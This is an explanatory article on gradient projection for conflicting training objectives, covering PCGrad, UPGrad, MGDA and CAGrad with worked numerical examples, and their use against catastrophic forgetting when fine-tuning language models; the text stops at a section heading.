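# Gradient projection for conflicting training objectives, from PCGrad to forgetting in language models

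## What does it mean for two training objectives to conflict?

Gradient projection is a technique for training a single neural network on more than one objective. An adjustment that makes the network better at one task can make it worse at another, so before each adjustment, the technique subtracts the part that would do the harm and applies the rest. Researchers developed the main versions between 2017 and 2020, mostly on small image classifiers and simulated robots, and have since adapted them to language models. The usual worry with language models is that training a model for something new, such as refusing dangerous requests, will make it worse at something it could already do. *Gradient surgery* is the broader term for any method that alters the gradients of separate objectives before combining them into one update.

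### Loss, gradient and step

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which in a large language model run to billions. Write them as one long list, θ. A loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network does on a task's examples, so lower is better. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore moves the other way:

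θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate, a small positive number.

To see what such a step does to a different task, one needs a way of predicting how a loss responds to a small change Δ in the parameters. The first-order expansion supplies it:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ⟨∇L(θ), Δ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks, and suppose we take a step against the first, Δ = −ηg₁. The loss of task 2 changes by about −η⟨g₂, g₁⟩. If the inner product is positive, task 2 improves without any training of its own. If it is negative, task 2 gets worse. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. The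 inner product is symmetric, so if learning task 1 harms task 2, learning task 2 also harms task 1.

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) turned this into a practical test. The inner product of the new task's gradient and the old task's gradient shows whether an update will damage the old task, so there is no need to apply the update and measure the result. The test works if the step is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear and the examples kept from the old task represent it fairly.

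### Conflicting gradients

Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, state the same condition through the cosine similarity, which divides out the lengths of the vectors:

cos(g₁, g₂) = ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A value of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are exactly opposed.

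Suppose a network has only two parameters, and the gradient is (4, −3) for task 1 and (0, 1) for task 2. The inner product of the gradients is 4·0 + (−3)·1 = −3, and since their lengths are 5 and 1, the cosine is −0.6. The obvious way to train on both tasks is to add the losses, which adds their gradients to give (4, −2). The table lists the first-order effect of a step against this sum and against three other vectors.

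| Step against | Task 1's loss | Task 2's loss | Sum of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3), task 1's gradient | −25η | +3η | −22η |
| (0, 1), task 2's gradient | +3η | −η | +2η |
| (4, −2), the plain sum | −22η | +2η | −20η |
| (4, 1), task 2 counted four times | −13η | −η | −14η |

With η = 0.01, a step against the plain sum of the gradients lowers task 1's loss by 0.22 and raises task 2's by 0.02. Task 2's loss rises because the inner product of its gradient with the sum is negative. Its own gradient contributes 1 to that product, and task 1's contributes −3.

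The last row shows that a step can lower both losses even when the gradients conflict. In this example, any weight on task 2 between 3 and 8⅓ would do the same. Every small step that helps one task hurts the other only when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients are not harmful in themselves, because adding the gradients is the right way to lower the summed loss. In the example, the plain sum does lower the summed loss, but it raises task 2's loss. Their method, PCGrad, is for cases where the gradients conflict and differ greatly in length, and the loss is sharply curved.

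A toy experiment in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) covers the whole range of the cosine. The experimenters trained a network of resistors, rather than a neural network, on one task and then on a second. The second task ranged from a copy of the first to its exact reverse. With identical tasks, the gradients lined up, and the further training left performance on the first task unchanged or slightly better. With the reversed task, the gradients pointed in opposite directions and forgetting was at its worst. A task halfway between caused far less forgetting than the reversed one. The cosine was erratic in this middle region, partly because one of the gradients can be very small near a compromise solution, and the direction of a very small vector means little.

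In large networks, the cosine between two gradients can also be near zero even though they conflict in some parts of the network. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports on a language model trained by reinforcement learning in several domains at once. The cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout, although performance in mathematics later fell. Splitting the same gradients by layer and module showed steady conflict in some modules and steady agreement in others. This is possible because the inner product for the whole model is the sum of the inner products for its parts, so positive and negative parts can cancel. The researchers treat the breakdown only as a hint about where the interference occurs.

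### Projection

The component of a gradient g along another vector h is (⟨g, h⟩ / ‖h‖²)h. Subtracting it leaves a vector perpendicular to h:

g − (⟨g, h⟩ / ‖h‖²)h

Geometrically, this projects g onto the plane perpendicular to h (with more than three parameters, a flat space with one dimension fewer than the parameter space). *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that the result is the closest vector to g in that plane. The projection therefore changes the update only as much as needed to make it perpendicular to h.

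In the running example, projecting task 1's gradient away from task 2's gives (4, −3) + 3·(0, 1) = (4, 0). To first order, a step against (4, 0) leaves task 2's loss unchanged and lowers task 1's by 16η. The unprojected step would have lowered task 1's loss by 25η, so the projection reduces task 1's progress on this step by about a third. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* that some progress normally remains. The inner product of the projected gradient with the original one equals the projected gradient's squared length, here 16, which is positive unless the projected gradient is zero. That happens when g lies entirely along h, and the step then changes nothing.

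Often there are several things to protect. One then computes a reference gradient for each: the gradient, on a small set of examples, of the ability or behaviour in question. All the vectors that one can build by scaling and adding these reference gradients make up the protected subspace, and the update has to stay in its complement, the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. Let the columns of a matrix U be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the protected subspace, and let P = UUᵀ. The projection onto the complement is

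(I − P)g = g − U(Uᵀg)

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the right-hand form to language models. This form requires one inner product for each column of U and avoids constructing the matrix P, which would have a billion rows and a billion columns for a model with a billion parameters.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-line proof that this works. Each protected gradient gᵢ already lies in the subspace that P projects onto, so Pgᵢ = gᵢ, and therefore ⟨gᵢ, (I − P)g⟩ = ⟨gᵢ, g⟩ − ⟨gᵢ, g⟩ = 0. The remaining change in each protected loss is of order η², which the first-order expansion leaves out.

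Reference gradients are rarely perpendicular to one another, so U has to be computed from them, usually with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. This takes the reference gradients one at a time, subtracts from each its components along the vectors already kept, and scales what is left to length 1. Skipping this step is an easy mistake, and it can give the wrong projection. For example, if the reference gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and the new gradient is (1, 1, 1), the correct projection is (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the component along each raw reference gradient instead gives (−1, 0, 1). This has an inner product of −1 with both reference gradients, so it harms both protected tasks, which the original gradient would have helped. Singh and colleagues print the formula with raw gradients when they describe the method of Farajtabar and colleagues, but both groups orthogonalise first in their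 own methods.

Even the correct projection, (0, 0, 1), has a drawback here. A step against it leaves both protected losses unchanged, whereas a step against (1, 1, 1) would have lowered them. Some methods, including PCGrad, therefore project only when the gradients conflict.

### Tasks together and tasks in sequence

All of this assumes that someone can compute the second gradient. Whether they can depends on the setting.

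In multi-task learning, the network trains on all its tasks at once with all the data available, so every task's gradient can be computed at the current parameters at every step. The traditional approach, also called scalarization, minimizes a weighted sum of the losses with fixed weights. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, point out that in most realistic cases no single setting of the parameters is best for every task, because the tasks compete for the network's capacity. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting does at least as well on every task and strictly better on one. These settings form the Pareto front, and moving along it improves some tasks while making others worse. A network that has not reached the front can still improve on one task without getting worse on the rest, whatever the sign of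 the inner product between the task gradients at that moment.

In continual learning, tasks arrive one after another. Farajtabar and colleagues define the problem so that all data from earlier tasks is inaccessible during training on a new one. The risk is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities as the network learns something new. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured it with twenty tasks, each requiring the network to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A single network trained on all the data in shuffled order reached an accuracy of 0.83 after one pass and 0.89 after five. The same kind of network, trained on the tasks in sequence, averaged 0.53 after one pass per task and 0.43 after five. So the network had enough capacity for all twenty tasks, and more training on each made the forgetting worse. An old remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier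 tasks into the training data for the new one, and so requires that those examples were kept.

### The language-model case

*Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), divides the training of language models into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns grammar and general knowledge by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically instructions paired with good responses. Alignment then uses human judgements to bring the model's answers closer to what people want.

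*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common method for this last stage, known as DPO. Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person preferred. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against a reference copy of the model from before this stage. Earlier methods trained a separate model to score answers and then applied reinforcement learning. DPO does neither, and one can project the gradient of its loss like any other.

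Fine-tuning can train a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B and A, with far fewer entries than W₀. The layer then uses W₀ + BA. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Only A and B receive gradients, so any projection happens in that much smaller space.

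Sun and colleagues describe the stages of language-model training as a sequence of tasks, as in earlier work on continual learning. They add that the loss changes between stages along with the data, whereas most of that earlier work kept to one kind of loss. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes fine-tuning from continual pre-training, in which a finished model is trained on perhaps 100 billion tokens of new text, and notes that the risk of forgetting grows with the number of training steps on the new data.

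In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with two million parameters, on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. In a large model the losses can be harder to spot, since they may affect reasoning or safe behaviour rather than a task the developer thought to test. The usual remedy is also hard to apply, because the pre-training data for most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is not public. Someone who fine-tunes such a model can neither replay the original text nor compute the gradient of the original loss, and has to find a substitute.

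## How does PCGrad remove conflicts between tasks trained together?

PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients") is for networks that learn several tasks at the same time. When two tasks' gradients conflict, it uses projection to remove the part of each gradient that opposes the other. It leaves gradients that agree unchanged, so tasks can still help one another. Yu and colleagues presented it as a small change to an existing training loop. It adds no settings to tune and works with any network whose tasks share parameters.

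### The algorithm

One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of examples, group them by task, and compute each task's gradient g₁, …, gₘ at the current parameters.
2. For each task i, make a working copy hᵢ of its gradient and put the other tasks in a random order.
3. Go through the other tasks in that order. If ⟨hᵢ, gⱼ⟩ is negative, replace hᵢ with hᵢ − (⟨hᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / ‖gⱼ‖²)gⱼ. Otherwise leave hᵢ alone.
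4. Add up the working copies and give the sum to the optimiser in place of the ordinary gradient.

Step 3 compares the working copy of one task's gradient with the original gradients of the other tasks. The procedure applies only to the shared parameters, so layers that serve a single task keep their ordinary gradient. Some later papers average the working copies instead of adding them, which changes the update only by a constant factor.

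The order of the projections can change the result only when there are three or more tasks, because each projection starts from what the last one left. A fixed order would therefore favour some tasks over others at every step. On a benchmark of 50 robot tasks, Yu and colleagues found that a random order did significantly better than a fixed one.

In the running example, projecting task 1's gradient, (4, −3), away from task 2's, (0, 1), gives h₁ = (4, 0), as before. PCGrad also projects task 2's gradient away from task 1's:

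h₂ = (0, 1) + (3/25)·(4, −3) = (0.48, 0.64)

The update is the sum of the two projected gradients, (4.48, 0.64). Its inner product with task 1's gradient is 17.92 − 1.92 = 16, and with task 2's it is 0.64, so the two losses fall by 16η and 0.64η. A step against the plain sum raised task 2's loss by 2η. PCGrad avoids that increase but reduces the summed loss by less, 16.64η instead of 20η.

The same thing happens with any two conflicting gradients. Each working copy is perpendicular to the other task's gradient, so only a task's own copy affects its loss. That loss falls by η(1 − cos²φ)‖gᵢ‖², where φ is the angle between the gradients. So to first order, PCGrad lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, in which case the update is zero.

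An identity from the appendix by Yu and colleagues gives another view of the method. For two conflicting tasks, the update equals

(1 − ⟨g₁, g₂⟩/‖g₁‖²) g₁ + (1 − ⟨g₁, g₂⟩/‖g₂‖²) g₂

This is a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights that change from step to step. In the example the weights are 1.12 and 4, so task 2 counts about 3.6 times as much as task 1. A weighted sum lowers both losses when this ratio is between 3 and 8⅓, as it is here. The shorter gradient always gets the larger weight. If the two gradients have the same length, both weights equal 1 − cos φ, and PCGrad's update is longer than the plain sum but points in the same direction.

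### What the optimiser does to the result

Yu and colleagues mostly passed PCGrad's update to Adam, a standard optimiser, rather than multiplying it by a learning rate directly. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and it scales each parameter's step separately, so the parameters no longer move by a multiple of PCGrad's update. Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* that guarantees against conflict hold only before momentum or this kind of rescaling is applied.

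With a small change to the example, the guarantee fails under Adam. Let task 1's gradient be (3, −4) and keep task 2's at (0, 1). PCGrad's update is (3.48, 0.36), and a plain step against it lowers both losses. Adam's first step, however, moves every parameter by the same distance and uses only the signs of the update, so it is a step against (1, 1). The inner product of (1, 1) with task 1's gradient is 3 − 4 = −1, so task 1's loss rises.

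### The tragic triad

PCGrad is meant for three conditions, which Yu and colleagues call the "tragic triad": conflicting gradients, gradients of very unequal length, and a sharply curved loss.

When one gradient is much longer, it dominates the sum, and the step mostly follows it. If the curvature is also sharp, the dominant task improves less than the first-order prediction, because its loss flattens out or rises before the step ends, and the other task can get worse by more than predicted. The standard picture is a steep, narrow valley. The long gradient points across the valley, so the parameters bounce between its walls and make little progress along the floor, where the other task would improve. In a two-parameter problem built to have such valleys, Yu and colleagues found that Adam stalled at a point where all three conditions held.

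They measure the difference in length with

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

which is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as they become more unequal. In the running example it is 10/26, or about 0.38.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 supports using PCGrad to minimise the summed loss of two tasks. It assumes that both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and that the gradient of their sum is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that moving a distance r through parameter space changes the gradient by at most Lr. L is therefore an upper bound on the curvature. Under these assumptions, PCGrad with a step size of at most 1/L converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed.

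That second possibility includes many points. On the Pareto front, no step can help one task without hurting the other, so the gradients are exactly opposed wherever neither is zero. Take a network with one parameter θ and the losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². At θ = 0.5 the gradients are −1 and 3. Their sum is 2, and gradient descent using the sum moves θ to 0, where the summed loss is lowest. PCGrad's update is zero because each projection removes the whole gradient, so θ stays at 0.5. Yu and colleagues answer that training uses noisy gradients from small batches, which are unlikely to be exactly opposed, and that they saw no such stalling in practice.

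The corollary for more than two tasks adds the assumption that the angle between PCGrad's update and the plain sum of the gradients never exceeds 60 degrees. The result depends mainly on this assumption. The corollary also allows convergence to a point where every pair of gradients is exactly opposed. This is impossible for three non-zero gradients, because two gradients that both oppose the third must point in the same direction.

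Theorem 2 is meant to show why PCGrad should beat the plain sum, and it uses the triad. Convexity is no longer required. Let ℓ be a lower bound on the average curvature along the plain step, with ℓ ≤ L, and define

ξ = (1 − cos²φ) ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖²

After one step of size η, the summed loss is at least as low with PCGrad as with the plain sum if

- cos φ ≤ −Φ, so the gradients conflict strongly relative to how unequal they are;
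- ℓ ≥ ξL, so the curvature is high;
- η ≥ 2/(ℓ − ξL), so the step is large.

The last condition is incompatible with Theorem 1, which allows a step size of at most 1/L. Since ξ cannot be negative and ℓ cannot exceed L, the difference ℓ − ξL is at most L, so the condition requires a step size of at least 2/L. The guarantees that PCGrad converges and that it beats ordinary training therefore never apply to the same run.

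In the proof of Theorem 2, the summed loss after an ordinary training step is at least its starting value plus (½ℓη² − η)‖g₁ + g₂‖². The theorem requires η ≥ 2/ℓ, which makes the bracket zero or positive, so the ordinary step doesn't lower the summed loss. The proof's upper bound for PCGrad is no lower than the starting value either. Theorem 2 therefore shows that PCGrad does no worse than a step that was too long to help, and it leaves open whether PCGrad lowers the loss. A smaller learning rate would be the obvious alternative.

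The running example shows how strict the conditions are. The gradients conflict strongly enough, since their cosine of −0.6 is below −0.38. But ξ is 0.64 · 32/20 = 1.024, so the curvature condition would require ℓ to exceed L, which is impossible. If task 1's gradient were twice as long, ξ would drop to about 0.81. Even in the most favourable case, the theorem would then apply only to steps of at least 10.7/L.

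An appendix adds a case with small steps and milder conflict, where cos φ lies between −Φ and 0. To first order, though, no update lowers the summed loss more than a plain gradient step of the same length. Any advantage PCGrad has on the summed loss in this case must come from a longer step, and a higher learning rate would achieve the same.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the triad in the first 100 iterations of a real training run, in which a simulated robot arm learned to reach for a target and press a button. The curvature stayed positive and rose. Among the iterations with conflicting gradients, the condition on the cosine held most of the time until the PCGrad agent began to learn the button task, and less often after that. This is decent evidence that the triad occurs, but it does not show that Theorem 2 explains the gains, because they did not check the condition on the step size.

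### The original experiments

The 2020 experiments fall into two groups, image tasks and simulated robots. The gains were far larger for the robots.

NYUv2 is a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks: labelling each pixel with one of 13 classes, estimating depth, and predicting the orientation of surfaces. Yu and colleagues added PCGrad to MTAN, a shared network with an attention module for each task, and kept one of MTAN's existing schemes for weighting the losses. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 17.67% to 20.17%, and the average error in surface angle fell from 31.25 to 30.01 degrees. Depth error fell only slightly, from 0.5927 to 0.5904. PCGrad with MTAN had the best score on eight of the nine measures they report. But they took the competing methods' scores from an earlier paper, so differences between the two groups' training runs could also affect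 the comparison.

"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" treats the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, as 20 tasks, each with 2,500 training images and 500 test images. One shared network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, against 67.7% for 20 networks trained independently. A routing network, which learns which of its modules to use for each task, reached 74.7%, and adding PCGrad raised its accuracy to 77.5%. On CelebA, which has 200,000 photographs of faces and 40 yes-or-no attributes, PCGrad had an average error of 8.69%, against 8.95% for an earlier method by Sener and Koltun based on the MGDA algorithm described below.

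The robot tasks came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm does things like open drawers, push objects and close windows. MT10 has ten such tasks and MT50 has fifty. All the agents used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that trains one network to choose actions and another to judge them. PCGrad altered the gradients of both networks. With PCGrad, a single agent learned all ten tasks in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50. Without it, a single agent learned fewer than half in either benchmark, even with a separate output layer for each task. Agents trained independently on each task eventually matched PCGrad's success rates, but they needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

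PCGrad changes both the direction and the length of the update, so Yu and colleagues tested each change alone. One variant used PCGrad's direction with the original length, and another used the original direction with PCGrad's length. Both did worse than the full method, and the length-only variant did much worse. That variant did about as well as GradNorm, an earlier method that rescales task gradients without changing their direction. They also compared PCGrad with a method that pushes the cosine between task gradients towards zero, whether the tasks conflict or agree. PCGrad did much better on MT10, which supports its rule of leaving gradients unchanged when they agree.

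The triad does not explain the image results well. It is meant to explain why training gets stuck, so relieving it should make the training loss fall faster. On NYUv2, the training losses fell at about the same rate with and without PCGrad, and results improved on held-out images in two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that PCGrad acts there as a regulariser, which helps a network generalise, rather than as a faster optimiser. PCGrad clearly improved training itself only in the robot experiments. Later studies with more carefully tuned baselines failed to reproduce many of the gains.

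### How three tasks can defeat pairwise projection

With two tasks, one projection per gradient is enough to remove the conflict. With three, projecting a gradient away from one task's gradient can bring back a conflict with another task that an earlier projection had removed. For example, suppose tasks 1, 2 and 3 have the gradients (−1, −1, 5), (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Task 2 conflicts with both of the others, whose gradients are perpendicular. PCGrad chooses the order of projections at random. Suppose that, for each task's gradient, it happens to take the other two tasks in numerical order.

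| Task | Original gradient | After one comparison | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1, 5) | (0, −1, 5) | (−1/2, −1/2, 5) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (26/27, −1/27, 5/27) | (25/54, 25/54, 5/27) |
| 3 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Sum | (−1, 0, 5) | | (−1/27, 26/27, 140/27) |

The row for task 1 shows the problem. Projecting out task 2's gradient gives (0, −1, 5), which no longer affects task 2 but conflicts with task 3, although the original gradient did not. Removing that conflict gives (−1/2, −1/2, 5), which conflicts with task 2 again. This conflict remains because PCGrad makes only one pass.

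The inner product of the final update with task 2's gradient is −1/27, so task 2's loss rises by η/27. This rise was avoidable, because (1, 2, 1) has inner products 2, 1 and 1 with the three gradients, so a step against it would lower all three losses. PCGrad still does better here than the plain sum, which would raise task 2's loss by η. Of the eight possible combinations of orders, the four that compare task 1 with task 2 before task 3 harm task 2, and the other four harm no task. The update is only about 15 degrees from the plain sum, so it satisfies the assumption of the corollary for many tasks, but that corollary covers only the summed loss and doesn't rule out harm to a single task.

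Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) give a worse case for PCGrad in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*. The gradients are (1, √3, z), (−2, 0, z) and (1, −√3, z), where z is a small positive number such as 0.1. Every pair conflicts strongly. Yet the plain sum is (0, 0, 3z), and its inner product with each gradient is 3z², so a plain step would help all three tasks slightly. If PCGrad goes through the tasks in the order listed, its summed update has an inner product of about −1.4 with task 1's gradient, so the step would harm task 1. Testing for pairwise conflict misses this, because a step's effect on a task depends on the inner product of that task's gradient with the whole update.

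Random ordering reduces this problem. In the example by Hu and colleagues, the sideways movements cancel when averaged over all orders, and the average update helps every task. But the average update can also harm a task. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) gives an example with the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1). No step lowers any of these losses without raising another, so a method designed to avoid harming any task should stop. PCGrad instead moves in one of four directions, depending on the order, and their average, (0.6, 0), harms the third task.

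### Projecting away from all the tasks at once

One fix is PCGrad+, a variant defined by Hu and colleagues that repeats the pass until the working copy conflicts with no task. In the table's example, the next two passes take task 1's copy from (−1/2, −1/2, 5) to (−1/4, −1/4, 5) and then to (−1/8, −1/8, 5). Each pass here halves the remaining conflict but never fully removes it, so in practice the loop needs a tolerance below which it stops. The result can still depend on the order of the tasks.

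UPGrad, by Quinton and Rey, goes straight to the answer. It considers the set of all vectors whose inner product with every task's gradient is zero or positive. This set is a cone, and a small step against any vector in it raises no task's loss to first order. UPGrad replaces each gradient with the closest vector in the cone, then averages the results:

d = (1/m) Σᵢ π(gᵢ), where π(g) is the vector y closest to g such that ⟨gⱼ, y⟩ ≥ 0 for every j

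For task 1 in the example, the closest vector is (0, 0, 5), which the repeated passes were approaching. The full update has inner products of about 8.33, 0.15 and 0.32 with the three gradients, so all three losses fall. With two tasks, UPGrad's update is exactly half of PCGrad's, so PCGrad has the same guarantees in that case.

UPGrad's update never conflicts with any task, however many there are. Quinton and Rey also prove that UPGrad converges to the Pareto front if the losses are smooth and convex and some technical conditions hold, including that the weights it gives the gradients stay bounded. Without convexity, as in a neural network, they prove only that the updates shrink towards zero.

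### Other ways to choose the update

MGDA, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, is older than PCGrad. Mathematicians developed it from 2000 onwards, and Sener and Koltun brought it to multi-task networks in 2018. It looks at all the weighted averages of the task gradients and picks the shortest:

d = Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ, with the λᵢ chosen to minimise ‖Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ‖, subject to λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1

This update, too, never conflicts with any task. Hu and colleagues show that if an update is a weighted average of the gradients and conflicts with none of them, then with smooth losses and a suitable step size, training approaches a Pareto-stationary point, where no direction lowers every loss to first order. The distance from stationarity, measured by the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients, shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps. They assume exact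 gradients and leave noisy batches for future work.

MGDA's weakness is that it favors short gradients. Quinton and Rey point out that once one task has finished learning, its gradient is zero, so the shortest weighted average puts all the weight on that task and training stops for every task. The stopping point is Pareto stationary even if the other tasks still have much to learn, so that guarantee can mean little. UPGrad avoids this because each gradient contributes in proportion to its length, so a tiny gradient can neither dominate the update nor cancel it.

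CAGrad, or conflict-averse gradient descent, starts from a different complaint. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, object that MGDA and PCGrad can stop anywhere on the Pareto front, depending on where training began, and so may serve one task well and neglect another. Their method stays near the average gradient g₀ and does the best it can for the worst-off task:

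maximise minᵢ ⟨gᵢ, d⟩ over all d with ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The constant c limits how far the update can differ from the average gradient. At c = 0 the method is ordinary training on the average loss, and as c goes to infinity it approaches MGDA. Liu and colleagues prove that for c below 1 the method converges to a stationary point of the average loss if the losses are smooth, though their bound loosens as c approaches 1. They tested the method on a two-parameter problem from five starting points. Ordinary training with Adam got stuck from two of them. MGDA and PCGrad reached the Pareto front every time, but where they reached it depended on the starting point.

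CAGrad can still harm a task. In the running example, the average gradient is (2, −1), which harms task 2. With c = 0.5, the update is about (2, 0.12), which helps both tasks. With c = 0.4, it is about (2, −0.11), and task 2's loss still rises. Quinton and Rey show that for every c below 1, there are cases where CAGrad harms a task. Setting c to 1 or more rules out conflict, but then the proof that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss no longer holds.

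The table applies these methods to the running example. The updates differ in length, so only the signs and the balance between the two tasks are comparable.

| Method | Update | Task 1's loss | Task 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (2, −1) | −11η | +η |
| PCGrad | (4.48, 0.64) | −16η | −0.64η |
| UPGrad | (2.24, 0.32) | −8η | −0.32η |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5η | −0.5η |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (2, 0.12) | −7.65η | −0.12η |

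MGDA treats the two tasks alike even though task 1's gradient is five times as long. PCGrad and UPGrad let the longer gradient keep most of its influence. Neither choice is always right, because a gradient may be longer because its task has more left to learn or only because of the units of its loss.

PCGrad does nothing when two gradients don't conflict. *Gradient Vaccine* (2020) studied models that handle many languages and found that the similarity between gradients correlated with both how closely related the languages were and how well the model performed. Its method, GradVac, therefore encourages closely related tasks to have more closely aligned updates, even when their gradients don't conflict. It brought significant gains in machine translation and on a benchmark of multilingual understanding. Aligning related tasks does not protect every task, so a task's loss can still rise.

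All of these methods except plain averaging normally need a separate gradient for each task. A stronger guarantee does not always produce a better network. Quinton and Rey ran a test that should favour UPGrad over PCGrad because it involves many objectives. They treated each training image as a separate task, with 32 images per step, and tuned the learning rate for each method. On photographs of house numbers, PCGrad reached 49.1% accuracy, against 69.6% for plain averaging and 69.7% for UPGrad. On satellite images, the figures were 59.3%, 68.5% and 73.0%. PCGrad matched the others on only one of the six datasets. Quinton and Rey attribute its poor results to its random ordering and the conflicts it fails to remove. UPGrad led plain averaging by less than half a percentage point on every dataset except the satellite images, where its lead was larger, and handwritten digits, where it was slightly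 behind.

Khosrowshahli and colleagues found similarly uneven results in networks that learn a single task from several loss terms. UPGrad improved an image-compressing network trained on five terms but worsened a simpler version trained on three. In one test, MGDA cut a measure of error in reconstructed faces from 79.0 to 46.6, but only after the researchers normalised the gradients.

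## Does gradient surgery beat a well-chosen weighted sum of losses?

Gradient surgery usually does not beat a well-chosen weighted sum of losses, at least on the benchmarks that researchers have re-examined. When they tuned both methods with equal care, PCGrad and similar methods mostly matched the weighted sum and sometimes did worse. This is partly because a projected gradient is itself a weighted sum of the original gradients, so PCGrad amounts to choosing new weights for the losses at every step.

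### Projection as reweighting

Take the one-sided case first, in which one alters only the new task's gradient, g₁, to protect an old task with gradient g₂. If the two conflict, projection gives

g₁ − (⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / ‖g₂‖²)g₂ = g₁ + c·g₂, where c = −⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / ‖g₂‖²

The inner product is negative, so c is positive. In the running example c is 3, and (4, 0) = (4, −3) + 3·(0, 1). A step against the projected gradient is therefore exactly the step one would take when training on L₁ + 3L₂. Projection may look like a way of leaving task 2 alone, but in fact it trains on task 2, with just enough weight to cancel the harm from task 1. (All this assumes that g₂ is the old task's gradient at the current parameters, which is not true of methods that reuse stored gradients.)

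A method that projects even when the gradients agree gives the old task (task 2) a negative weight. With g₁ = (4, 3), for instance, the projection is (4, 3) − 3·(0, 1) = (4, 0), which removes the part of the update that would have helped task 2.

PCGrad applies the one-sided formula to each task in turn. In the running example the two working copies are g₁ + 3g₂ and g₂ + 0.12g₁, which is where the weights of 1.12 and 4 come from. For any number of tasks, Proposition 3 of Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, describes PCGrad as multiplying each gradient gᵢ by

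1 + Σⱼ dⱼᵢ, summed over the other tasks j, with 0 ≤ dⱼᵢ ≤ ‖gⱼ‖ / ‖gᵢ‖

Here dⱼᵢ is the multiple of gᵢ that PCGrad adds to task j's working copy. It is never negative, because PCGrad projects only when gradients conflict. The upper limit holds because projection never lengthens a vector. With more than two tasks, dⱼᵢ also depends on the random order of the projections. In the earlier three-task example, projecting in numerical order gives the tasks weights of about 1.04, 3 and 2. If PCGrad projects task 1's copy against task 3 before task 2, the third weight drops to 1.5.

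These weights only partly make up for gradients of unequal length. In the running example, task 1's gradient is 5 times as long as task 2's, and PCGrad lowers task 1's loss 25 times as much. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a study of networks trained to satisfy physical equations, derives this quadratic dependence for any two conflicting losses. It proposes scaling the two projected gradients to the same length before adding them. In the example, this gives the direction (2, 1). Dividing each original gradient by its length and adding the results gives the same direction without projection.

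Every PCGrad step is also a gradient step on some weighted sum of the losses, but the weights change during training. Experiments are needed to tell whether one fixed set of weights would do as well over a whole run.

### Equal weights with better training

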